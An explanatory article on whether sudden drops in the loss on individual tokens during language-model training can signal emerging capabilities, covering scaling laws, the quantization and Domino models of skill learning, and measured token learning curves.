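# Per-token loss as an early signal of new capabilities in language models

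## Token loss, averages and what counts as a capability

Per-token loss measures how well a language model predicts each token, or piece, of a text. Developers mostly watch its average over a large body of text. That average falls smoothly during training, but some abilities, such as repeating a string of numbers from earlier in the prompt, can appear suddenly. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the losses of single tokens and small groups of tokens for sudden drops that don't show up in the average, and to ask whether such drops could give early warning of a new ability.

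A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes this prediction repeatedly on a huge collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm makes a small adjustment to the parameters, called a training step, so that the model would have given slightly higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

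### From one prediction to an average

Take the sentence "I really like chocolate", the example in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). After the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability $p$. The token loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

Per-token loss is measured in nats. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and 1 gives zero. Loss has no upper limit, but a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the size used in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report loss in bits instead; one nat is 1.44 bits.

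A token loss is measured on one token at one position in one text. "Chocolate" after "I really like" and "chocolate" after "a bar of dark" are separate tokens in context, each with its own loss, and a model may learn to predict them at quite different times.

The aggregate loss is the mean of the token losses over a whole evaluation set $\mathcal{I}$:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \ell_i$$

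Per-token loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity" (perplexity itself is $e^L$). Developers normally measure it on held-out text, which they exclude from training so that a low loss can't result from the model having already seen the text. These evaluation sets can be very large. Ajroldi and colleagues use 204,800 sequences, about 838 million tokens.

Mean loss is a poor guide to the loss on a typical token. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on each of about 10 million held-out tokens for models of several sizes in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but they added almost nothing to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats).

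*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's aggregate loss figures and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards between developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated how quickly loss fell across 13 OpenAI models on a fixed held-out set of the company's own code: about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until early 2026, and 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that figures from different companies are not directly comparable, because their tokenizers split text differently and their training data differ. It also quotes a more fundamental objection from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

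### Checkpoints, seeds and three kinds of curve

To follow a model through training, researchers save copies of it, called checkpoints. Pythia, a family of openly available models that much of this research relies on, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Researchers can see what happens between two checkpoints only as a difference between them. The gaps are often wider than Pythia's. For example, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training.

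The result of a training run also depends on its seed, the random starting point, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much of the result is due to chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tested when each model learned to continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the training step at which they did so varied between seeds even at the same size.

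A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the aggregate loss falls as training grows. The usual form is a power law,

$$L(a) = k\,a^{-\alpha} + E$$

where $a$ is the quantity that grows, $k$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $a$ became. For the first six Pythia models Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 against parameter count (the seventh and largest did not fit the trend). At that exponent, a model ten times larger has a mean loss about 17% lower. As Liu and colleagues observe, a law of this kind gives the amount of improvement to expect from more computation and leaves open which skills the improvement consists of.

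The quantity $a$ can be any of three things, and "a sudden drop" means something different for each. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied all three, which makes the contrast easy to see:

- **Training steps.** The points are checkpoints of a single run, in their case a model of 1.5 billion parameters that trained on 300 billion tokens.
- **Amount of data.** Each point comes from a separate, completed run. They made 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter design, on budgets from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens.
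- **Model size.** Each point is a different model. They trained 60, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each.

Training steps and amount of data are not interchangeable axes, because a checkpoint halfway through a long run is not equivalent to a finished run of half the length. Developers commonly make the weight updates smaller towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the size of this drop varies with model size, data and settings.

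A more serious mistake is to treat a jump between model sizes as a jump during training. Suppose that a finished 70-million-parameter model fails at some task and a finished 160-million-parameter model succeeds. A chart of performance against model size shows a jump, but it doesn't show how either model changed during training, and the larger one may have improved gradually over 100,000 steps. The opposite can happen too, since averaging over seeds can make abrupt jumps at different times look like gradual improvement. The two kinds of jump would also give different kinds of warning. Warning of a jump within a run has to come from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, while warning of a jump between sizes has to come from a smaller model that has already been trained.

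### How an average hides a step

Suppose that some skill matters for 1 token in every 100,000, and that when the model acquires it the loss on those tokens falls from 6 nats to 1. For the tokens concerned this is an enormous change: the probability of the right answer goes from 0.25% to 37%. The aggregate loss moves by

$$\frac{6-1}{100{,}000} = 0.00005 \text{ nats}$$

Acquiring the skill lowers the mean loss by about 0.00005 nats, which is too little for anyone to notice. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, the mean loss on a fixed sample of text falls from 2.801 at step 5,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000. That is about 0.000025 per step, so the drop from the skill equals about two steps of ordinary progress. The drop is also smaller than the variation due to chance. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports repeated training of a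 1.5-billion-parameter model on three independently drawn pools of text. The standard deviation of the final losses was between 0.00021 and 0.00318 nats, depending on the settings, or 4 to 60 times the size of the drop.

A sudden drop within one run is better compared with the variation in score between neighbouring checkpoints than with the scatter between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this variation checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise. But even without this noise, a steady decline of 0.025 nats every 1,000 steps would hide the drop.

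The individual token losses still contain this information. An evaluation set of 10 million tokens has about 100 of the relevant tokens, and anyone who knows which tokens to check can easily see a 5-nat fall in their loss.

Now let the whole evaluation set consist of such groups. Say there are 1,000 of them, all the same size, and each drops by 3 nats at its own moment. Each drop takes 3/1,000 = 0.003 nats off the aggregate, so after $k$ groups have dropped the loss stands at

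$$L = L_{\text{start}} - 0.003\,k$$

The average loss falls in 1,000 tiny drops, which look like a slope on any ordinary plot. If the drops are evenly spaced and checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, seven groups drop between one checkpoint and the next, and the recorded curve falls by 0.021 nats each time. If the timing is random, the number of groups varies by two or three either way, which makes the curve slightly uneven. If many groups drop early and ever fewer drop later, the curve flattens and can follow a power law. The 0.022 nats a year that OpenAI's models gained before 2026 would equal the drops of about seven of these groups, although that figure was measured on code and the comparison is only one of scale.

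Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, illustrate the same point with S-shaped curves. Each curve falls sharply at a different time, but their average has no sharp fall, and the more curves there are, the harder it is to see any one fall. They call a rapid drop in loss over a short part of training a breakthrough, and they call it hidden if the overall curve shows no sign of it at that point. A breakthrough stays visible in the overall curve only if it affects a large share of the tokens or if the loss on many groups of tokens drops at the same time.

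The arithmetic shows only that the aggregate curve could contain sudden drops in the loss of individual groups. A thousand groups that each fell gradually by 3 nats over the entire run would produce exactly the same curve. Michaud and colleagues conjecture that skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, but the average loss alone cannot confirm this.

### Why a loss drop is not a capability

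A capability is reliable success at a kind of task, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding the bug in a program. The success must be reliable because a model that samples its answers will sometimes produce a correct one by chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the probability of success exceeds zero by a clear margin. The absence of a capability is hard to establish, because a model that fails 128 times out of 128 could still have a true success rate of about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

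Emergence is the appearance of a capability that was absent, or too weak to measure, earlier in training or in smaller models. Dating it requires a criterion. Liu and colleagues followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models and dated each task's emergence to the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 50% or 80%. They also tried a threshold relative to each model's own best score, but the order in which tasks emerged was consistent across models only with the fixed threshold. Baherwani and colleagues studied single prompts and dated emergence to the moment when the correct token became the most probable one.

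Under that last definition, the size of a drop in loss can easily be a poor guide to whether the model starts to succeed. If the right token's probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.2, its loss falls by 4.4 nats. But if some wrong token has a probability of 0.5, a model that outputs its most likely token still gets the answer wrong every time. If the right token later rises from 0.42 to 0.48 while the wrong one falls from 0.5 to 0.44, the loss falls by only 0.13 nats, but the model now gets the answer right.

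Aggregate loss can improve while a particular skill gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* tests indirect object identification, in which the model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the mean loss fell at every checkpoint measured, from 3.734 to 2.801 nats. Over the same period, accuracy on the task first fell below the 50% expected from guessing and then recovered.

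Models with equal losses can also differ in capability, though the evidence for this varies in quality. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) describes seven versions of one model. Their training losses on ordinary text were within about 0.003 nats of each other, but their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, differed by up to 3.7 percentage points. The test had 350 questions, so the gap was 13 answers, and much of it could be luck.

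A better example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 has a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o has 127. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, accounts for much of the difference. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, although it helps forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier of those models. Even fine-grained monitoring of pretraining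 loss would miss such gains.

### Three separate questions

Whether token losses can serve as an early signal therefore depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Do token losses fall in steps?
2. Does a step mark the arrival of a capability?
3. Does anyone see the step early enough for it to matter?

Only measurements of individual tokens can settle whether the losses fall in steps. Wang and colleagues report that they do, with a plateau, a drop and another plateau. Even if this is right, a given drop may not mark a new capability, because a model can also learn to predict a token by memorizing the passage that contains it. A drop that does mark a capability may happen at the same time as the capability appears, and so give no advance warning.

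In the runs by Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the correct token stayed very small until the ability emerged, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. At Pythia's checkpoint spacing, that usually leaves less than 1,000 steps for an early warning. However, probability may be the wrong measure to plot. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks like a flat line at zero on a probability chart, but it lowers the token's loss by 6.9 nats.

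## How discrete skills could add up to a smooth loss curve

Real loss curves usually follow a power law, whereas evenly spaced drops in the loss on equal-sized groups of tokens would make the mean loss fall in a straight line. Anyone who thinks that language models learn in steps therefore has to explain why the timing and sizes of the steps produce a power law. Michaud and colleagues propose an explanation called the quantization model, in which the steps add up to a power law because the usefulness of skills also follows one.

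### From a list of skills to a power law

The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. A well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, and scaling up means getting further down the list.
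3. The frequency with which predictions rely on each quantum follows a power law.

The word "quanta" comes from Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. (Engineers also use "quantization" for storing a network's parameters at lower precision, which is unrelated.)

Number the quanta from most to least used. The share of tokens whose prediction relies on quantum $k$ is then

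$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ in their main experiment. At that value 32% of tokens rely on the first quantum, 1.3% on the tenth and 0.05% on the hundredth.

Now suppose that each token relies on exactly one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ before the model learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta has a mean loss of

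$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k$$

Because the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

The floor is $a$, the loss of a model that has learned everything. What remains above the floor is proportional to the share of tokens that rely on quanta the model lacks. For large $n$ an integral approximates that sum:

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

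So the excess loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, about 31% of tokens still rely on a missing quantum after the model has learned 10 quanta, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta learned removes about 60% of the remaining excess loss.

The assumption that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every quantum is unrealistic, but the result changes little without it. When Michaud and colleagues let rarer quanta start from a higher loss, they still got a power law, with a logarithmic correction in some versions.

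### Exponents for size, data and training steps

Nobody can count quanta directly, so the model needs a link between $n$ and something that developers control.

For model size, suppose every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A model with $N$ parameters then has room for about $N/C$ quanta, and the excess loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

For data, suppose that a model needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum before it can learn it. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $D\,p_k$ examples of quantum $k$, so the last one the model learns is the one for which $D\,p_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$,

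$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L - a \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

The exponent for training steps is the same, but the derivation is different. Rarer quanta contribute less to each parameter update, so we can suppose that the time to learn quantum $k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$. If the first quantum takes $T$ steps, quantum $n$ takes $T\,n^{\alpha+1}$ steps, and a model trained for $S$ steps learns $(S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta.

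With $\alpha = 0.4$, the exponent is 0.4 for model size and $0.4/1.4 \approx 0.29$ for data or steps. Making the model ten times larger removes 60% of the excess loss, while using ten times as much data removes 48%. Learning twice as many skills takes twice the parameters but 2.6 times the data.

These derivations treat model size and data as separate limits on how far down the list a model can get. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not fully separate in real networks, since larger networks also learn more from the same data.

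### A task built from known skills

To test whether the mechanism works in an actual neural network, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset, called multitask sparse parity, from skills they chose themselves. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is a 1, which marks the input as belonging to one of 500 subtasks. The other 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the network has to answer whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. The network is trained only on the inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn what the control bits mean and find the right three task bits for each subtask among 161,700 possible triples.

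The frequencies of the subtasks follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the data, and the rarest about 1 input in 17,000. A batch of 20,000 inputs therefore contains roughly 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

Small networks with one hidden layer behaved as the theory describes. The loss on each subtask stayed near the level of guessing for a while, then dropped to almost zero. This drop came earlier for more common subtasks, and the mean loss across subtasks fell smoothly, as an approximate power law. The same thing happened when the researchers varied the amount of data or the width of the network. The network failed at each subtask below some scale and succeeded above it. The results for width were noisier, possibly because the random starting point affects which subtasks a small network learns.

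The exponents didn't match as well. The measured exponent for training steps was about 0.45, compared with a predicted 0.29. Part of the reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. But using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. The limited number of subtasks may explain some of the rest. The formula assumes infinitely many, but here there were 500, so the mean loss has to fall faster than a power law as the network runs out of subtasks to learn.

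The parity experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a power law in a trained network, which was not obvious, but it is limited evidence about language because parity is an especially favourable test case. Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the third flips it half the time. Partial knowledge therefore doesn't lower the loss, so a plateau followed by a drop is almost certain. For many things a language model learns, such as which words tend to appear in medical articles, partial knowledge lowers the loss from the start.

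Even in parity, the steps don't require anything indivisible inside the network. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a much simpler model that has the parity functions built in and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill $k$ is the product of two adjustable numbers, as if they sat in successive layers. When one grows, the other grows faster, so progress feeds on itself. The strength $r_k$, as a fraction of its final value, follows an S-shaped curve:

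$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0} - 1\right)e^{-c\,p_k t}}$$

where $r_0$ is the strength at the start of training and $c$ is a constant. The model reaches the halfway point at a time proportional to $1/p_k$, so the assumption that Michaud and colleagues had to make about learning time comes out here as a result. Nam and colleagues derive the same exponents for size, data and steps. They also get one for computation, $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$, or about 0.17 when $\alpha = 0.4$. After they adjusted a single constant to a real network learning one parity, the formula correctly predicted when a network would learn each of five.

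The formula also gives the width of a step. If $r_0$ is 0.001, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 64% as long as reaching the halfway point. A skill centred on training step 1,000 would take about 640 training steps to learn, and one centred on step 100,000 would take about 64,000. Whether learning looks sudden therefore depends partly on the chart's time axis. The two curves have the same shape on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the later skill looks like a gentle slope across 64 of Pythia's checkpoints.

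### Tokens that depend on several skills

Every token discussed so far relies on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene, and they call tokens that depend on several quanta polygenic.

A model that has learned nothing has a loss of around 10.8 nats on the word after "The capital of Australia is". The loss might fall to 7 when the model learns that a name is likely here, to 4 when it learns that the name should be a city, and to 0.5 when it learns that the capital is Canberra. The loss curve for this token would then have three sharp drops, possibly tens of thousands of training steps apart. If 40 quanta each lowered the loss a little, and the drops overlapped, the curve would look smooth.

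Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but loss on most tokens improved at several. If the theory is right, most tokens seem to be polygenic, meaning that predicting them depends on several skills.

However, a token that depends on two skills doesn't always show two drops in loss. The staircase appears only if each skill lowers the loss by itself, which depends on how the skills combine. Two extensions of the parity task show the difference.

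*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which Michaud wrote with Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark, introduced a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. An input can switch on two subtasks at once, and the answer is then the parity of all six relevant bits. A network that has learned only three of the six still can't do better than guess, so the loss hasn't changed even though half of the learning is complete.

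Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combined parities in another way, which they call hierarchical sparse parity. The subtasks form trees. The answer to a subtask at the root of a tree is a plain parity. The answer to any other subtask is the NAND of its own parity and its parent's answer, which is 0 only if both are 1. A network that can compute a subtask's own parity but not its parent's answer can therefore solve part of the subtask. If the parity is 0, the answer must be 1, but if the parity is 1, the network has to guess.

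Before the network has learned either part, the best possible loss is about 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three times out of four. Learning the subtask's own parity lowers it to 0.5 bits, and learning both parts lowers it to zero. In one of 32 such subtasks that Minniti and colleagues plotted, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits, stayed there for a while, and dropped again when the network learned the part that all 32 had in common.

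A plateau halfway down the loss curve can thus be a sign that a model has one part of a skill and lacks another. But a model may have part of the skill even if its loss hasn't moved at all.

### Skills that depend on each other

The original model treats quanta as independent. Each has its own frequency, and learning one does not affect the learning of others. Liu and colleagues, who studied the order in which language models learn simple tasks, criticise the hypothesis for leaving out how skills build on one another. Michaud and colleagues had already raised this doubt and suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy.

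Skills can also affect each other just by competing for the same updates. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were proportional to $1/p_k$. It only began to improve quickly once the network had learned the more frequent one, which they call the Domino effect.

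The proposed cause is the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes. The simplest optimizer adds up the changes that would improve each skill, so the skills don't interfere with each other and the model learns a rare one slowly. Other optimizers adjust for the size of the changes. An extreme version moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the errors only to choose between up and down. Until the model has fully learned a common skill, that skill's errors determine the direction for nearly every parameter, and the rare skill barely improves. Once the common skill is complete, its errors vanish and the model learns the rare one at full speed. Adam, the optimizer used in these parity experiments and a common choice for language models, falls between the two.

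In the idealised Domino model, the network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same time, $t_0$. After $S$ steps it has learned $S/t_0$ skills, so the excess loss is proportional to $S^{-\alpha}$, with the same exponent as for model size. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the step at which a skill is learned would be proportional to $p_k^{-0.71}$. Michaud and colleagues measured $p_k^{-0.81}$, which lies between this and their own prediction of $p_k^{-1}$.

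For a model to learn skills strictly one after another, each skill must be far more common than the next. Under a power law, this is true only of the first few skills. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the second skill is 38% as common as the first, but the 101st is 99% as common as the 100th, so those two should be learned at about the same time. In simulations, *Physics of Skill Learning* found clean sequential learning only for steep distributions and the first few skills, while learning of the rest overlapped.

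Both theories use an exponent for model size to make a prediction for steps or data, which can be compared with measurements. The table includes two fits to the same data from Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how to divide computation between model size and training data.

| Case | Size exponent | Predicted for steps or data: quantization model | Predicted for steps or data: Domino model | Measured |
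|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity | 0.4 (from the theory) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, later refit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Both theories predict too low an exponent for parity and too high an exponent for Pythia, and which theory does better on Chinchilla depends on whose fit one uses. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several earlier studies and judged the data too messy to support or contradict their model.

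Minniti and colleagues offer a more general account of the order in which skills arrive. The time to learn a quantum $q$, for a model that already has the set of quanta $I$, is

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is the demand for the quantum, the share of examples that need it. The numerator, $\kappa_q(I)$, is its conditional complexity, which is how far the parameters have to move before the skill works, divided by how effectively training on the relevant examples moves them in that direction. This complexity depends on what the model can already do. In the paper's example, computing $x^8$ is hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a model that can square a number, because squaring $x$ three times gives $x^8$. A skill can therefore be in constant demand and still arrive late, because the model has to learn its prerequisites first.

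They tested the effect of frequency on 64 two-bit parities that were equally complex but appeared at different rates. The loss on each parity dropped sharply, while the weighted mean loss fell over a span 22.6 times as broad as the median individual drop. More frequent parities tended to be learned earlier, but frequency didn't fully determine the order, even in a task built to isolate it. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was -0.80, where -1 would mean that the order followed frequency perfectly.

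With trees of subtasks, changing the data could also change the order in which the network learned them. When examples of the child subtasks were only 1.1 times as common as examples of the parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct shortcut that didn't use the parent. This makes a prerequisite less reliable as a warning, because a skill that came before another in one training run may not do so in the next if the mix of data has changed.

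Their most realistic test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learned from 300 examples to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The researchers had not built separate skills into this dataset, so they had to recover them from the training run. For each predicted word and each stretch of training, they calculated how much the overall update should reduce that word's loss. They then approximated the results with a small number of factors, each with a fixed set of predictions and its own curve over time. This produced 13 candidate quanta. Three arrived almost at once, and the others arrived in separate bands between about step 250 and step 1,500. Later quanta tended to cover fewer predictions, as the theory requires. A second network built from these quanta, with 36% as many parameters, gave the same most likely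 next word as the original 84.7% of the time.

The reverse engineering is impressive, but it is weaker evidence that the quanta are real. The method assumed, rather than found, that each factor either covers a prediction or doesn't. It gave 13 factors because the researchers stopped when the next one explained less than 3% of the variation, and a finer decomposition had 22. If quanta are indivisible, their number shouldn't depend on how fine the decomposition is. The combined curve of the 13 factors had a correlation of 0.991 with the improvement in held-out loss, but almost any two curves that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested the framework on natural language, where skills may develop gradually.

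### What would count against the theory

The theory has had one clear success with ordinary text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The standard Chinchilla formula adds one term for model size to another for data, which implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount in small and large models. In their 20 combinations of size and data, larger models gained more. A law that Michaud derived from quanta in 2026 allows for this:

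$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct training tokens and $A$, $B$ and $E$ are fitted constants. Size and data both limit the number of skills, so more data does little for a model that has no room for more skills. The law had a typical error of 0.013, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula, even though it has one fewer constant to fit. A variant by Xu and colleagues, with an extra constant for how sharply one limit gives way to the other, had an error of 0.008. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and their largest dataset 400 million distinct tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

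Still, this evidence concerns the aggregate loss. It supports the idea that size and data jointly limit how much a model can learn, but the formula would work equally well if the amount learned were a continuous quantity rather than a number of discrete skills.

Other accounts of scaling laws don't involve discrete skills. In one, a network approximates a smooth function over data that effectively vary in only a few dimensions. More parameters allow a finer approximation, and the number of dimensions determines the exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both this account and the quanta account from one mathematical model of data, as two different regimes. Both regimes produce a power law, so we can't tell from the mean loss which one applies to language.

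If every token relied on one quantum, with the same loss before and after the model learned it, the losses of single tokens would cluster around two values. Michaud and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen in Pythia. So the simplest version of the theory is false for language, and the theory has to include polygenic tokens, which rely on several quanta.

In this theory, a token whose loss drops sharply once is monogenic, meaning it depends on a single quantum. A token with two drops depends on two quanta, and one with a smooth decline depends on many. This makes the theory hard to test, because enough small steps can closely match any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden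 quanta. They add that even the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run at each model size.

The theory is testable only if quanta explain more than the shape of one loss curve, and the best candidate is shared timing. Suppose that loss on 50 tokens in unrelated documents drops around step 20,000 of a run, and someone concludes that the tokens depend on the same quantum. In a second run with a different seed, the drop might come at step 26,000 instead, but it should come then for all 50. If some drop at 12,000 and others at 40,000, they did not depend on the same quantum. If this kept happening with other groups of tokens, there would be no shared timing for quanta to explain. The test requires examining each run separately, because averaging the runs would blur the drops.

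Denser checkpoints would also test whether the steps are real. If they are, their number should stay the same as the measurements get finer. If each apparent step keeps breaking into smaller ones, "discrete" describes only the checkpoint spacing. It would also be a problem if many token losses rose for long periods during training, since a model that only adds useful skills should improve steadily. *Physics of Skill Learning* can produce such rises, but only by letting skills interfere when the network is too small to keep them apart, which drops the assumption that skills are independent, the one that made the derivation so simple.

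The most direct test would be to remove nine tenths of the examples of one skill and leave the rest of the data unchanged. The skill should then arrive ten times later under the quantization model, and about five times later under the Domino model with $\alpha = 0.4$. No delay would count against both. The version with conditional complexity is harder to refute, because a skill that arrives at the wrong time can always be explained as more complex than anyone thought. It is testable only if someone measures the complexity before the skill arrives, and so far Minniti and colleagues have only a rough proxy, which they calculated after training.

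## What the losses of single tokens do in real training runs

The mean loss can't show whether a model learns in steps, so researchers have recorded the losses of single tokens throughout training. Studies since 2022 have consistently found that losses on different tokens fall at very different times but in a similar order from one run to the next, and that many losses rise for a while before they fall again. Researchers disagree about whether a typical loss drops suddenly between two plateaus or goes through a long decline that gradually slows.

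### Early measurements

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) sorted tokens by whether the model was still learning them in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They used checkpoints of OPT, a family of models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each token in context, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity (one divided by the probability of the correct token) at every checkpoint after some starting point, such as 10% of the way through training. A clear downward slope meant the model was still learning the token, and a clear upward slope meant it was forgetting it. They counted a token as already learned if there was no clear slope and the first and last values were within 5% of the average.

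The share of learned tokens grew as training went on. Most of them were punctuation or function words such as prepositions. Larger models also showed no further improvement on tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model had finished learning after 10% of its training, but smaller models were still improving on tokens that the largest model had finished learning. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting some other tokens, while in larger models the perplexity of those tokens first rose and then fell. When Xia and colleagues plotted the curves against overall validation perplexity, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. This suggests that the models all learn tokens in roughly the same order, and that larger models get further.

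A straight-line fit can't distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual one, since both can have the same average slope. The scheme also left out about 40% of tokens, whose curves were too irregular for any of the three groups.

Michaud and colleagues found sharp drops in loss on some tokens by comparing seven fully trained Pythia models of different sizes. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and each is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before. A drop that appears to happen at one size could therefore be a gradual decline over a 2.6-fold range of sizes.

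The best evidence on the role of chance comes from Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each with a different seed and text order, and recorded the losses of 1 million tokens from unseen text. Each run had 222 checkpoints, spaced 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end, so late in the run each checkpoint came about 2.5% further into training than the one before.

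The same token behaved similarly in every run. Its curve in the second run was typically closer to its curve in the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Out of a million tokens, about 700 would be closer. This similarity partly reflects the height of the curves, because a token that is easy to predict at the end of one run is easy in all of them. Final losses had a correlation of 0.98 between runs. The correlation for when the model learned a token was lower, at 0.84. Much of that agreement comes from word frequency, which alone explained 76% of the variation in learning time.

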